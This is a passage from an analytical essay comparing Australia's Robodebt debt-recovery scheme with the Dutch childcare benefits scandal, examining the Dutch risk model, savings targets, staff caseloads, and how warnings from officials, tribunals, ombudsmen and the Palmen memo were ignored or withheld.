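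The Dutch tax publication Nextens, relaying an investigation by RTL Nieuws and Trouw, reported that a childcare centre in Almere complained after the office stopped benefits for half its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother who testified to Van Nispen's committee, said that her benefit stopped at once, without a letter or a phone call. She later read in her file how staff and the fraud team had discussed the parents at her childcare centre. By her account, they meant to punish the parents and set everything to zero.

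### What an official decided

When the model selected an application, an official had to release the draft award before it could become a formal decision, so the parent might have to wait for the new payment. The tax administration described this effect to the authority. Amnesty cites the same page of the authority's report for the stronger claim that selection immediately suspended a family's benefits, but the authority wrote only that a high score *could* lead to a delay. In a group investigation, people had to decide to stop the payments, and they could do so for many parents at once.

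By 2009 staff were already blocking people's benefits on suspicion of fraud alone, or because a document had not yet arrived. They recorded the blocks in a spreadsheet that was out of date or incomplete. A parent might send in the missing document and still receive nothing because nobody had lifted the block.

The official handling a selected application could look through the data the parent had entered, contact the parent, and ask for documents. In its supervision plan for 2011, the office had already announced that it would question people less often beforehand and that more of them would have to object afterwards. The office presented this as more efficient, and it moved work from the office to parents, much as Robodebt did when DHS stopped writing to employers.

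The official then judged the documents and, if they were in order, could approve the application despite a high score. If the official approved it in full or in part, the office paid the benefit and any arrears. Dutch officials therefore had more discretion than Craig Simpson, whose Robodebt managers had told him not to question the policy.

The official did not know which indicators had produced the score. An official who knew that a long distance between home and childcare had raised the score could have asked the parent about it and closed the case if the explanation was good. Without that information, the official had to search the whole file for a fault. Files on complicated benefits often contain one, and under all-or-nothing recovery even a small fault was enough for the office to reclaim the whole benefit. The official also couldn't tell the parent what had raised the suspicion. Amnesty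 found that parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer, so they could not know which document would clear them.

According to Amnesty, an official could also label the parent a fraudster, however minor the error. This was probably the most consequential choice left to the individual official, because the amounts alone could then be enough to label the parent's conduct as intent or gross negligence.

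Work instructions also limited what officials could decide. An internal memo of August 2009 reported unrest among staff who could tell that something was wrong with a case but were not allowed to depart from their instructions. The memo was about fraud, so some of them may have wanted to be stricter with applicants, but the same instructions would have bound an official who wanted to be more lenient.

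### How far it was an algorithmic scandal

In its full report on the affair, Amnesty International called the tax authorities' algorithmic model a small but important part of the scandal and said it was not tracing all the harm to the model. It used almost the same words in its Dutch question-and-answer document, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021). Its press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), was less careful. It stated that the authorities had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents "as a result" of the algorithmic system, which encouraged the common view abroad that the affair was a case of a racist algorithm.

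The inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives attributes the affair mainly to flawed laws that made people responsible for complicated information, treated their mistakes as fraud and allowed very large repayment demands. It covers the risk model as one of several cases of discriminatory, poorly controlled data use.

The timing supports the inquiry's view. The first large repayment demands with serious consequences for families date from 2008 to 2010, but the model did not exist until April 2013. Those families' problems came from the advance payments, the strict recovery and the blocks that officials imposed by hand.

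A rough comparison of numbers also suggests that the model did not select most of the victims. One employee said that officials received 100 applications a month from it. At that rate, they would have received about 8,000 between May 2013 and the end of 2019, with some families appearing more than once. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The office may have checked more than 100 applications in some months, and some of the 42,000 parents may turn out not to qualify. But to account for most of the victims, the model would have had to select several times as many families as the employee described.

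The office did not need the model to discriminate. In the "high benefit, high risk" selection, 21 per cent of the group at the top did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5 per cent of other applicants, according to figures reprinted by Van Nispen's committee. The difference in income was even larger, with 82 per cent of the group having a family income below 20,000 euros, compared with 7 per cent of the others. These differences follow partly from selecting people with high benefits. But the officials who searched for all Ghanaians or all Bulgarians were openly selecting by nationality.

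The model mattered because it helped determine whose file an official opened, and a small fault could cost a family 19,200 euros. If two families had made the same mistake, the one with the higher score was more likely to lose its entire benefit. Alexandra van Huffelen, then state secretary for finance, acknowledged this in December 2021, writing that people whom the model ranked as most likely to have made errors had run a greater risk of a large correction because the office applied the law too strictly.

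The model helps to explain why some foreign, single and low-income parents faced more checks than others, why they waited for payments, and why nobody could tell them the reason. It does not explain the size of the debts, which came from all-or-nothing recovery, or the refusal of payment plans, which came from the intent or gross negligence label. The CAF investigations explain why many parents at one childcare centre could lose their benefit together. Under the same recovery rules, the parent in the example would have owed 19,200 euros even if she had been selected some other way, without the model. Proportionate recovery would have reduced her debt to 192 euros, but the biased model would still have been unlawful and humiliating.

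It remains uncertain how much the scores influenced the group investigations. The tax administration told the data protection authority that the CAF team had used the model only to see whether a tip involved many applications with high scores, not to choose its cases. In April 2022 another state secretary, Aukje de Vries, corrected part of the government's account. Staff had added the scores to the assessments of a screening team, which had a role in starting CAF investigations within the benefits office. Some parents whom the office pursued because of their childcare agency may therefore have come to its attention partly through the model. Van Nispen's committee could not determine how many, or reconstruct how the model had operated, because the finance ministry did not supply the model or the results of its runs.

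## Targets, savings and staffing

The Australian government committed to a savings figure for Robodebt before DHS had sent any trial letters. DHS managers then needed enough cases to reach that figure, and compliance officers had to get through them. Dutch officials also worked under pressure, but at different points in the process, and that pressure probably explains less of the harm there.

### What the government promised

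The idea for Robodebt came from DHS's customer compliance branch. By 2014 members of the branch, including the manager Scott Britton, were under increasing pressure to carry out more reviews. Commissioner Holmes attributed this pressure mainly to a general belief that welfare compliance was a good source of savings, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

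In June 2014 the branch proposed averaging income in more situations than the department's policy allowed. In its minute, the branch suggested promoting the change as a way to reduce paperwork for third parties such as employers. That year DHS also compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand. Just over 95 per cent of the averaged debts differed from the hand-calculated ones, but DHS still sped up work on the proposal.

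Early versions of the proposal put the potential savings at 1.2 billion dollars (The New Daily, 2022). Andrew Whitecross, a DSS official who had advised strongly against the proposal, testified that Mark Withnell of DHS seemed "particularly unhappy" that this sum might be at risk. Whitecross said that a methodology had produced the figure, but that "the number itself was a goal of the process" (Canberra Daily, *Key robodebt figures front royal commission*). His account of Withnell's mood is weak evidence because it is one official's impression of another, but Holmes also found that the projected savings were a fundamental reason for putting the measure in the 2015 budget, although DHS had not tested it adequately and its designers did not think it was ready.

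The makeup of the Senate helps to explain why this kind of saving appealed to ministers. Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015, conceded in evidence that the government badly wanted to balance the budget and that a hostile Senate made it hard to change the law. Finn Pratt, who ran DSS, testified that choosing between savings proposals meant considering which ones the Senate would pass. Unlike a cut to benefit rates, a compliance measure that supposedly needed no new law would not have to pass the Senate. A cabinet committee considered the measure on 25 March 2015, which left DHS 14 weeks to prepare for the 1 July start date.

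The promise to save 1.2 billion dollars also determined roughly how many people DHS had to review. In the 2015 pilot, about 70 per cent of reviews led to a debt, and the average debt was 2,546 dollars, which works out to about 1,780 dollars per review. At that rate, DHS needed around 670,000 reviews, even if it recovered every dollar. The old process, with its 20,000 reviews a year, would have raised about 36 million dollars a year. That estimate is probably too low, because officers used to pick the largest discrepancies, but no plausible correction brings it near the promised amount. DHS could meet the savings target only by doing far more reviews than its officers could have handled in the old way.

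In December 2016, as public criticism of the online system was growing, the government added to the target by announcing further compliance savings from its election platform. Holmes found that these savings contributed significantly to its plan for a balanced budget. Parliament had also removed the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, so DHS could pursue older cases.

The government budgeted for the scheme to save a total of 4.772 billion dollars between 2014–15 and 2021–22. The Attorney-General's Department puts the actual saving at an estimated 406 million, or about 8.5 per cent of that. Building, running and winding back the scheme cost about 971 million, so it lost roughly 565 million. (AAP's larger figure for the cost of Robodebt consists mostly of written-off debts and compensation.) Holmes attributed the shortfall partly to the staff DHS had to bring in when the online system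 failed, and partly to budget estimates that overstated the number and average size of the debts.

### How the targets reached managers

Karen Harfield, the DHS general manager for customer compliance, gave the most direct evidence on how the targets affected decisions. She testified in December 2022 that senior staff had resisted overhauling the scheme because the government's budget targets required more interventions, according to The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022). Harfield was describing other people's motives, and she had some reason to emphasise the pressure from above because she was responsible for compliance herself.

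Holmes's finding is close to Harfield's account. She concluded that DHS staff were under intense pressure when the online system opened in 2016, and that the system's many faults were not surprising. She also found that stopping was never an option because the department remained focused on savings, numbers and the promises it had made. This finding concerns the department as a whole and doesn't establish what any particular manager would have done without the targets.

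Britton's evidence helps explain why bad results did not lead DHS to reduce the targets. He described pressure to get the measure through at the end of 2014, and a fear of giving superiors bad news. In the 2015 pilot, far fewer recipients responded than the budget estimates had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but according to an email that November, Withnell had advised that it would not go to her. Holmes thought that either Campbell had preferred to hear the results orally or staff had withheld them out of the fear Britton described, but she did not decide which.

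A low response rate should have been a warning about the savings, since it's hard to establish a debt with someone who can't be reached. But Robodebt raised averaged debts against people who didn't respond, so a lower response rate meant more averaged debts. A manager who looked only at the number of debts would have seen no problem. This probably contributed to the unintended spread of averaging that Harfield noticed in 2016.

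*How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, an Australian National University policy brief, draws on research by Jacob Priergaard (2024) to argue that senior bureaucrats had been extending compliance policies bit by bit for 30 years to meet annual budgets. DHS delivered services but was not responsible for the policies behind them, so it had no other way to meet demands for savings. This explains why DHS kept proposing compliance measures, but if the practice was 30 years old, something else must have changed by 2015.

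Services Australia told the commission that better technology had let DHS keep more of its matches with tax records and consider how to deal with more discrepancies. Under a 2004 protocol, DHS should have destroyed at least some of these old records, and voluntary government guidelines on data matching called for a decision on further action within 90 days. Holmes inferred that DHS had instead kept the records and used them to propose "cleaning up" about 860,000 discrepancies.

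DHS therefore created much of its own backlog. Many of the cases in the queue in 2015 were there because it had kept old records and then promised the government money from them.

### Numbers at the compliance officer's desk

Craig Simpson, the former compliance officer, described "a total obsession with getting numbers". He said managers told officers whether they were meeting their key performance indicators, but not what the indicators were. The spreadsheet that ranked officers, he said, took no account of recipients' welfare. Not knowing the target could make it harder for officers to slow down, since they couldn't tell how many careful checks they could do and still meet it.

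Simpson's evidence covers one workplace in 2015. *Day 41* (2023), the Robodebt Royal Commission's list of exhibits for the day he testified, includes draft minutes of a Customer Compliance Branch Performance Committee from December 2015 and emails about a quarterly debt meeting. The exhibit titles are consistent with a department that closely monitored its numbers, but they do not show how many cases an officer had to finish in a day.

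Holmes found that the scheme had increased workloads, put pressure on staff and damaged the morale of some of them. These employees felt they risked making wrong decisions and misinforming people about their rights. Holmes did not assume that the employees who came forward were typical, and said that readers should bear this in mind when considering her findings about staff.

AAP reports a related official finding that some senior officials delegated large and unsustainable amounts of work to junior staff, then deflected accountability. The finding appears alongside criticism of an intimidating leadership culture under Campbell and others. "Junior staff" could include policy and project staff as well as compliance officers, so the finding is better evidence about the department's management than about daily caseloads.

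The staffing plan also did not work as intended. Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell, testified that the government had expected almost all reviews to take place online but had to abandon that idea because recipients needed someone to call. The government did not want to employ more public servants for this work, so in 2018 DHS began using labour-hire companies, on top of a growing number of short-term contracts. Leon described difficulties with bringing in these workers. They added capacity, but temporary workers could not have had much experience of reading pay histories and were in a weak position to argue with permanent managers.

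### An invented day with 12 cases

This example uses invented figures to show how a volume target limits checking. An officer has 450 working minutes a day and must finish 12 cases. Accepting the computer's figure takes 15 minutes, including the paperwork, and checking a case properly takes 90.

Accepting the figure in all 12 cases takes 180 minutes, which leaves 270. Each proper check adds 75 minutes, so the officer has time for only three. At least nine cases therefore go through without a proper check, however conscientious the officer is.

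Suppose four of the 12 figures are wrong and the officer can't tell which. An officer who checks three at random will find one wrong figure on average, and the other three wrong figures will go out as debts. The override rate will be about 8 per cent, although a third of the figures were wrong. An experienced officer may do better by checking the most suspicious cases, but with only three checks the override rate can't exceed 25 per cent.

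Cutting the target from 12 cases a day to eight would help less than a manager might expect, because the officer could still check only four of them. To check every case, the officer would need a target of five. A department that has already promised the budget savings from a target of 12 would have to more than double its number of officers or admit that it cannot deliver those savings.

### What a careful check cost the officer

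The officer in the example could accept five other cases in the extra time that one proper check takes. If managers count debts raised, those five cases might add five to the officer's total. The check adds one if the debt is correct and nothing if the officer finds no debt. A ranking like the one Simpson described therefore puts an officer who prevents a false debt at a disadvantage to a colleague who approves one.

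The spreadsheet counted debts raised, whether or not a review later upheld them, so a wrong debt did not lower an officer's figures. Many recipients never requested a review, and when they did, a different official might correct the mistake. The first officer would not learn of it unless someone passed the result back. Managers also had little information about wrong debts, because reviewers had finished few appeals when DHS wrote up the pilot.

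Staff could suffer a great deal from wrong debts, but this did not discourage anyone from raising them. Employees had to take calls from distressed and frightened people, and one told the commission about hearing suicide attempts over the phone. In the online version, software had issued the notices, so the employee answering a call might have had no part in the decision and no way to prevent the next false debt.

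This comparison assumes that officers cared about their ranking. Some cared about other things, and Simpson left after about six months because he found the work incompatible with his values. But if the officers most troubled by the work leave, as he did, those who remain will on average be more willing to meet targets, even if no manager orders anyone to ignore an error.

### Workloads in the Dutch benefits office

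The Dutch benefits office coped with its large number of applications partly by postponing work. At first it paid applicants before checking their claims, and from 2011 it planned to let more people object afterwards. Handling an objection might well take an official longer than an early phone call would have, and the family could be without money in the meantime.

For the applications that the risk model selected, shortage of time is a weaker explanation. If a proper check took 90 minutes, as in the invented example, the 100 applications a month that one employee described would take 150 hours, or 20 working days of 7.5 hours, which one full-time official could just about manage. Real files may have taken much longer, and the same officials surely had other work, but a caseload of 100 a month is no reason to think that they had to approve the model's selections unread.

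The number of checks could still do harm. The office made up the number with lower-scoring applications, which was a kind of volume target, so a family's chance of being checked depended partly on how many other families looked suspicious that month. Under all-or-nothing recovery, a thorough official who found a 200-euro shortfall in one of these extra files could cost the family its whole benefit. With more time per file, officials would have been more likely to find such shortfalls.

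Caseload pressure is easier to see in the decisions about repayment. To judge whether a parent had acted in bad faith, an official would have had to read the correspondence and perhaps speak to the parent, whereas comparing a debt with the 3,000-euro threshold takes seconds. Lack of time may also be why officials never lifted some of the blocks on payments.

A better-staffed office would probably have answered parents sooner, lifted blocks and considered payment plans individually. But it would still have demanded 19,200 euros from the family in the earlier example under the same recovery rule.

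### Rival explanations

In Australia, the strongest alternative explanation to caseload pressure is that instructions left officers no discretion. An officer who must average the income of everyone who does not respond will produce the same debt whether the review takes 15 minutes or three hours. A parliamentary committee report quoted by Barnold Law (2022) also describes a case involving a client with an acquired brain injury, in which Services Australia employees could not override automated processes.

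Two changes to the scheme provide a rough test of whether DHS needed more staff to stop false debts. Tenille Collins, then a DHS director, testified that in December 2016 she switched off automatic debts for people who did not reply. From February to August 2017, DHS also suspended the use of averaged tax data for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. Neither change required DHS to hire enough officers to examine every case. Managers could stop a large category of false debts by changing an instruction or a setting, and the debts could resume when they changed it back.

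The later versions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. DHS had brought in more staff by then, yet it still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debt calculations between 2017–18 and 2019–20. The share was probably higher in the first online version, where 76 per cent of people had averaged debts, though that figure counts people rather than debts. Extra staff may have helped some recipients find better evidence, but averaging remained the default for the others.

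Some evidence also suggests that staff involvement made a difference. In the first online version, about 20 per cent of completed reviews ended without a debt. In the third version, where officers took over disputed cases, about 48 per cent of people who received a first letter had no debt raised. The higher figure may include people whose reviews DHS never finished, and the department had also changed its letters. Still, we would expect a rise of this size if many recipients had a good explanation and could now give it to someone.

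Time and instructions also interact, so it is difficult to divide the blame between them. Suppose five of the 12 recipients in the invented example respond, which is roughly the pilot's response rate of 40 per cent. The officer can properly check the other seven only by asking their employers, which DHS had stopped its officers from doing.

| Cases the officer can check properly | Target of 12 cases a day | As much time as needed |
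|---|---|---|
| Using only what recipients supply | 3 | 5 |
| Asking employers as well | 3 | 12 |

If DHS had given the officer unlimited time but kept the instruction, the officer would have properly checked two more cases. Letting the officer ask employers without allowing more time would have added none. Making both changes would have added nine. Workload therefore seems hardly to matter if one looks only at the top row, and the same is true of the instruction if one looks only at the left-hand column.

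Poor training explains less than either of these, at least for experienced staff. Luke Baker and other employees felt unprepared. According to Baker's evidence in Bannister, staff heard in 2015 that the new system would recoup billions of dollars. But Simpson and some of his colleagues recognised the invalid assumptions early on without any special training. Colleen Taylor, another compliance officer, was concerned that the process could not find all the information needed to investigate a discrepancy. They could see the problem but had no authority to fix it. Lack of training better explains mistakes by labour-hire workers, who arrived years after DHS had settled the method.

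Suspicion of claimants clearly influenced ministers. Morrison presented himself as a "welfare cop", and Alan Tudge, the human services minister from 2016, talked of cracking down. Holmes found that welfare fraud was minuscule and that Tudge knew it was a very small part of non-compliance. Ministers' suspicion may explain why the government was comfortable making recipients disprove their debts, but it explains less about how staff handled cases. Simpson said he could count on one hand the cases he had handled with any indication of dishonesty, and he still had to process the rest the same way.

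Suspicion explains much more in the Netherlands. Workload might lead an office to select files by a crude rule, but retrieving the records of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants for childcare benefit and discussing parents at fortnightly meetings created work. Officials also chose whether to label someone a fraudster, and it is hard to explain applying that label after a small error by lack of time alone. The thresholds for intent or gross negligence are more ambiguous, because applying them saved time but also meant assuming the worst about people with large debts.

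The Australian evidence is least helpful in explaining why an individual officer approved a particular figure. An officer who followed the instruction, met the target and doubted the recipient would have produced the same debt as one who followed it reluctantly. The instruction was also partly a product of the target, since dropping the employer enquiries was one way DHS made so many reviews possible. To separate the effect of workload from the other influences, an investigator would need to compare officers who had the same powers but different caseloads, and to know how many of the debts they approved later proved wrong.

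## Objections from staff, lawyers, courts and watchdogs

Australian and Dutch officials objected early and in writing. An official at Australia's Department of Social Services wrote in November 2014, about eight months before Robodebt began, that income averaging did not fit the law. In March 2017 a specialist at the Dutch benefits office told its managers that the office had acted reprehensibly. Few people who received such warnings disputed them. Many assumed that someone else had dealt with the problem, some with good reason, because colleagues had misled them.

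### Legal advice that never reached the Cabinet

David Mason, acting director of the DSS branch responsible for rates and means testing, wrote in an email that DSS would not support DHS's proposal because officials had to assess employment income fortnight by fortnight. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists his email among more than a dozen warnings that the Royal Commission described. DSS's lawyers also advised in 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with social security legislation.

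In January 2015 Murray Kimber, a DSS branch manager, said that the plan would need a change in the law. He also drafted an email saying that it fundamentally changed how the system assessed income, though later versions used milder language. Andrew Whitecross told DHS that the plan was probably unlawful and inaccurate, and that it defeated the purpose of fortnightly assessment, which is to pay people when they most need the money. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, emailed her concerns about what she called the "smoothing process".

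Some DHS staff had doubts too. Tenille Collins was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or anyone outside the department. According to Macdonald, Collins's colleague Jason Ryman shared her reservations but felt he had no time to act on them.

DSS's objections mattered because it was responsible for the policy, and Scott Morrison had authorised DHS to develop the proposal only in consultation with DSS. During the drafting, Mark Withnell of DHS told Kimber and another DSS official, McBride, that the scheme would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that Withnell knew averaging would be central to the scheme and had deliberately misled them. He would have had little reason to mislead them if DHS could have ignored DSS.

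The proposal went to the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee as one of 51 social services items for the budget. It mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. Ministers could assume that the two departments would have told them if the proposal needed a new law. An honest account would have been difficult for both departments, because the government would have had to take a bill to a hostile Senate or give up the savings.

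Withnell may not have meant to deceive the ministers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it possible that Ryman and Scott Britton had persuaded him by late February that no new law was needed. If so, he accepted the opinion of two colleagues at the agency that had to deliver the savings over that of the department responsible for the policy.

Kathryn Campbell, who ran DHS, called the omission an "oversight". The Canberra Times reports that Holmes thought such an oversight would have been extraordinary for someone of Campbell's seniority. Holmes found instead that Campbell had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

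McBride said he learned only in January 2017 that DHS was averaging incomes, and called it a "complete surprise". By then he had moved to another part of the department. He agreed with Holmes that DHS had misled DSS, but told her that dealing with it was "no longer my job", according to The New Daily (2023). To act, he would have had to accuse another department of deceit over a budget measure that was already in the newspapers and that he no longer had any say in.

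### Colleen Taylor's emails

In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and to the department's Compliance Help Desk because she feared that averaging would create debts for people who owed nothing. She also wrote that officers had to ignore evidence that there was no debt, and were "being asked to commit a fraudulent act".

The scheme's designers badly needed this information, because Taylor could see in a particular file that the average contradicted the evidence, and DHS had little other information about wrong debts. But a supervisor and a help desk could not change the rule. They could reasonably have assumed that policy staff and lawyers had approved it, although DSS had advised against it. A supervisor who told staff to stop averaging would also have had to explain why the team's numbers had fallen.

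In February 2017, a year after her first attempt, Taylor emailed Campbell, the head of the department, to say that it had dramatically changed how it assessed income and calculated debts over the previous 18 months. Taylor worried that others were misleading Campbell about the scheme, and seems to have expected her to act once she knew. But Holmes found that Campbell was uninterested in hearing about problems, whoever raised them, according to The Northern Daily Leader. Campbell was later found to have breached the public service code, including by responding inadequately to whistleblowers, as reported in The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024).

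Campbell had a lot to lose by agreeing with Taylor, because the government had raised the savings target only two months earlier and DHS was about to restart debt-raising after the January pause. Taylor retired in mid-2017. By then she thought the public service callously indifferent to the people it served, according to The Canberra Times.

### Outside experts who checked a part

Several outside bodies examined Robodebt in 2017, but most of them looked at something other than whether an average could prove a debt.

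The Digital Transformation Agency, a federal body that advises on online services, reviewed the online system in January. It had four days for work it had expected to take four weeks, so its staff warned others not to portray their involvement as an endorsement of the proposed changes for users. They evidently saw that other officials could easily use a quick review as a reason not to check the system themselves.

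From February, Data61, part of the national science agency, studied the accuracy of the tax office's data. It received faulty data, so Holmes considered its report of limited use, but better data would not have settled the legal question.

Alan Tudge, the human services minister, also ordered an investigation by the accounting firm PwC. DHS told the firm that a visual presentation midway through the work was sufficient, so PwC never produced a final report and DHS had no formal findings to answer. Holmes said a PwC partner's evidence about this "challenged credulity", according to The New Daily (2023).

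The tax office was in a stronger position because Robodebt could not run without its data. In December 2016 it raised concerns about how DHS was using the data. In July 2017 one of its directors, Tyson Fawcett, asked DHS for an assurance about that use and for urgent talks within a week. Otherwise, he wrote, DHS should "cease and desist". InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) reports that DHS refused and insisted that the scheme continue. Cutting off the data would have been a much stronger step than asking DHS for an assurance, but it would have put the tax office in open conflict with another department over a government budget measure.

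On 20 July 2017 Peter Hanks, a barrister specialising in administrative law, presented a conference paper arguing that averaging was unlawful. A DHS general counsel, Maris Stipnieks, was in the audience and passed a summary to Campbell. DHS could have asked the Solicitor-General for an opinion at that point. It would have cost very little compared with the scheme, but a clear written "no" from such a senior lawyer would have been hard to set aside. In 2018 Campbell's successor, Renée Leon, also raised concerns about lawfulness with the department's chief counsel. DHS did not obtain the Solicitor-General's opinion until September 2019.

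### Tribunal rulings that were cheap to lose

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal checked the method, and some rejected it. Terry Carney, a law professor who worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, told the Royal Commission that he had been sceptical since he first learned of the budget papers. He said the scheme's central method lacked "simple mathematics", according to ABC News (2023). In 2017 the tribunal ruled that DHS could not legally enforce debts calculated in this way.

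But a ruling at the tribunal's first level had little effect beyond the case it decided. As the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains, these hearings were private and the applicant was the only party present. The decisions were also unpublished, so other recipients could not use the reasoning in them. DHS could ask for a second review, but that would have forced it to defend averaging.

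At the pilot's average debt, losing 1,000 cases at the tribunal would have cost DHS only about 2.5 million dollars, or roughly 0.14 per cent of the debts the government unlawfully asserted. But applying the tribunal's reasoning to everyone would have ended most of the scheme.

A colleague of Elizabeth Bundy, who ran DHS's internal reviews, expressed concern in an email shown to the Royal Commission that failing to appeal against a "zero-debt" decision would "open up Pandora's box". Bundy agreed in evidence that the department would have had to appeal such rulings if it disagreed with them (The New Daily, 2023). DHS did not appeal or change its practice.

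Bundy had not read the 2017 ruling. She told the commission that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*. That is about 33 decisions per person per year, which doesn't sound impossible, though her staff had other work. But it would have been enough for someone to notice the few decisions that rejected the department's method and bring them to her.

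Bundy had not read the 2014 legal advice either, because it was "an extremely busy time", and she had "made the assumption these things had been resolved". This was almost purely institutional deference, since her job was to review debts and she assumed others had settled whether the method behind them was lawful. Her explanation also involves caseload pressure at a senior level, but reading one piece of legal advice takes about an hour. It would have been harder to tell DHS afterwards that her reviewers could no longer uphold averaged debts.

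### What the Commonwealth Ombudsman was shown

Louise Macleod, a director in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, proposed an investigation in January 2017 because of press coverage and complaints from people who dealt with the scheme. On 16 January, representatives of the office met Serena Wilson of the Department of Social Services. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's account, the Royal Commission found that Wilson did not tell them about the 2014 legal advice.

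DSS later handed over the 2014 advice, combined in one document with a new advice from 2017. Holmes found that the new advice was wrong and had been influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. DSS said the two differed because DHS had changed its plans for averaging after DSS objected in 2015, so the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. That was untrue, and the instructions given to the lawyer in 2014 would have shown it, but DSS withheld them. A corruption finding against Wilson followed in 2026.

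In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law and policy. AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* notes that much of his report concerned poor service, such as long telephone waits and unclear explanations of debts. DHS could fix many of those faults without ending income averaging.

It is hard to blame the Ombudsman's staff for believing a deputy secretary, but they had legal advice that cast doubt on averaging, and their own report described in detail how DHS averaged incomes. They could have compared the two, insisted on seeing the lawyer's instructions or obtained an independent opinion. Any of these would have delayed the report and probably led to a dispute with two departments. After the report came out in April, anyone else with doubts had one more reason to think an independent body had looked into the matter.

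### The Dutch "Hawaï" case

In the Netherlands, several warnings arose in one CAF investigation, CAF-11 Hawaï. It began with health service reports about a childminding agency. In 2014 the benefits office stopped payments to parents who used the agency. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), a reconstruction commissioned by the finance ministry, describes what the office called a soft stop, which allowed the office to end payments before the parents' deadline for sending documents had passed.

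One parent took the office to court. In November 2015 a district court awarded her 7,112 euros in benefit for January to August 2014. The office appealed to the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, and lost on 8 March 2017.

The Council of State kept all-or-nothing recovery, which required a parent to have paid the costs for the whole year, but made an exception because the benefits office had stopped the benefit carelessly and broken the rules on suspending payments. The judges therefore assessed the months before and after the stop separately. The office's director told PwC that until then the court had always accepted the loss of a whole year's benefit when part of a parent's contribution was unpaid. An official with doubts about full recovery could take those earlier rulings as proof that judges had checked it. Abandoning the rule altogether would probably have cast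 doubt on many of the court's earlier decisions.

The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against Dutch public bodies, was already looking at the same case. The parents' lawyer had complained that the office was taking far too long over seven objections from three clients, and had said that many others were in the same position. In November 2016 the Ombudsman decided to investigate how the whole group had been treated. His report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("no power play but fair play"), appeared on 9 August 2017 and covered 232 families. He found that the office had given too little weight to the parents' interests, had not treated them fairly when it ended their benefits and had been slow to deal with their objections.

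Unlike the Australian Ombudsman, he had reached the right conclusion about how the agency treated people. His finding helped the families very little at first. The office resumed talks with their lawyer that month but still wanted documents from each parent before it would pay anything. The lawyer ended the talks in September.

### A memorandum without a date or an addressee

Sandra Palmen joined the benefits office in September 2016 as its first coordinator of legal and technical standards. Most of the office's posts required only a basic vocational qualification, and its operational teams had almost no specialists. A manager asked her to look at the Hawaï file, and she wrote her advice two days after the Council of State's ruling.

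She thought the office had started with a strong case against the childminding agency but had undermined it by using the wrong legal ground, acting carelessly and breaching parents' rights. She asked how the office could have stopped the benefits of 300 people in this way and left objections unresolved for two years. She recommended upholding the parents' complaint, compensating them through a settlement and reconsidering the office's procedures. She also predicted heavy criticism from the Ombudsman and warned that the matter would reach the state secretary if managers ignored his recommendations.

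Palmen sent the memo on 13 March 2017 to the management team member she reported to. This manager forwarded it to a colleague, who replied that the consequences of their "uncoordinated" actions were alarming and that the director must know at once. The colleague also suggested removing a sentence in which Palmen said that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal and that she would have advised against it. The new sentence said only that the office could or should have made a different choice.

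All five members of the management team received the memo, and they discussed it briefly at an away day on 14 March. The minutes from a week later record an admission that the office had "certainly" acted incorrectly in a number of cases. The team set up a working group to talk to the parents' lawyer and later had staff redesign some procedures. But the director did not mention the memo to the director-general above him. He told PwC that he had wanted to wait for the Ombudsman's findings.

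The working group also rejected Palmen's central proposal. It objected, fairly, that parents who signed a settlement would lose the right to appeal, and it offered to recalculate their benefits if they could prove their entitlement. The lawyer answered that documents had been the original problem, because the office had left them unread or argued about what counted as proof. She wanted one settlement for all her clients and compensation for the harm done to them, but the office said the law did not allow this. If the managers had accepted the memo in full, they would have had to pay hundreds of people without proof and admit that the office had treated them unlawfully.

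Those involved told PwC that they had followed up the memo together with the court ruling and the Ombudsman's investigation. Members of parliament were not persuaded, and when a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House of Representatives, debated the memo in its 2022–23 session, the chair said the office had not followed the advice to compensate parents. The minutes support both accounts, since the managers responded but did not compensate the parents.

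Palmen left in May 2017, partly because she and the managers disagreed about where her role belonged in the organisation. Her memo had no date, addressee or signature, and nobody had sent it to the management team's secretary, so it never entered the archive. PwC found no sign that the memo left the benefits office before June 2019. By then Menno Snel, the state secretary, wanted to know whether anyone had expressed doubts earlier, and Palmen sent the memo in again. A briefing paper mentioned it, but officials replaced that paper three days after starting it, and PwC found no clear explanation for the change. One employee asked another not to circulate the memo or save it in the ministry's document system, and later said this was to keep the reconstruction of its history clean.

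Officials also told PwC that the memo was no longer relevant in 2019 because its contents were known from the court ruling and the Ombudsman's report. In 2017 the director had held it back because the Ombudsman had not yet reported.

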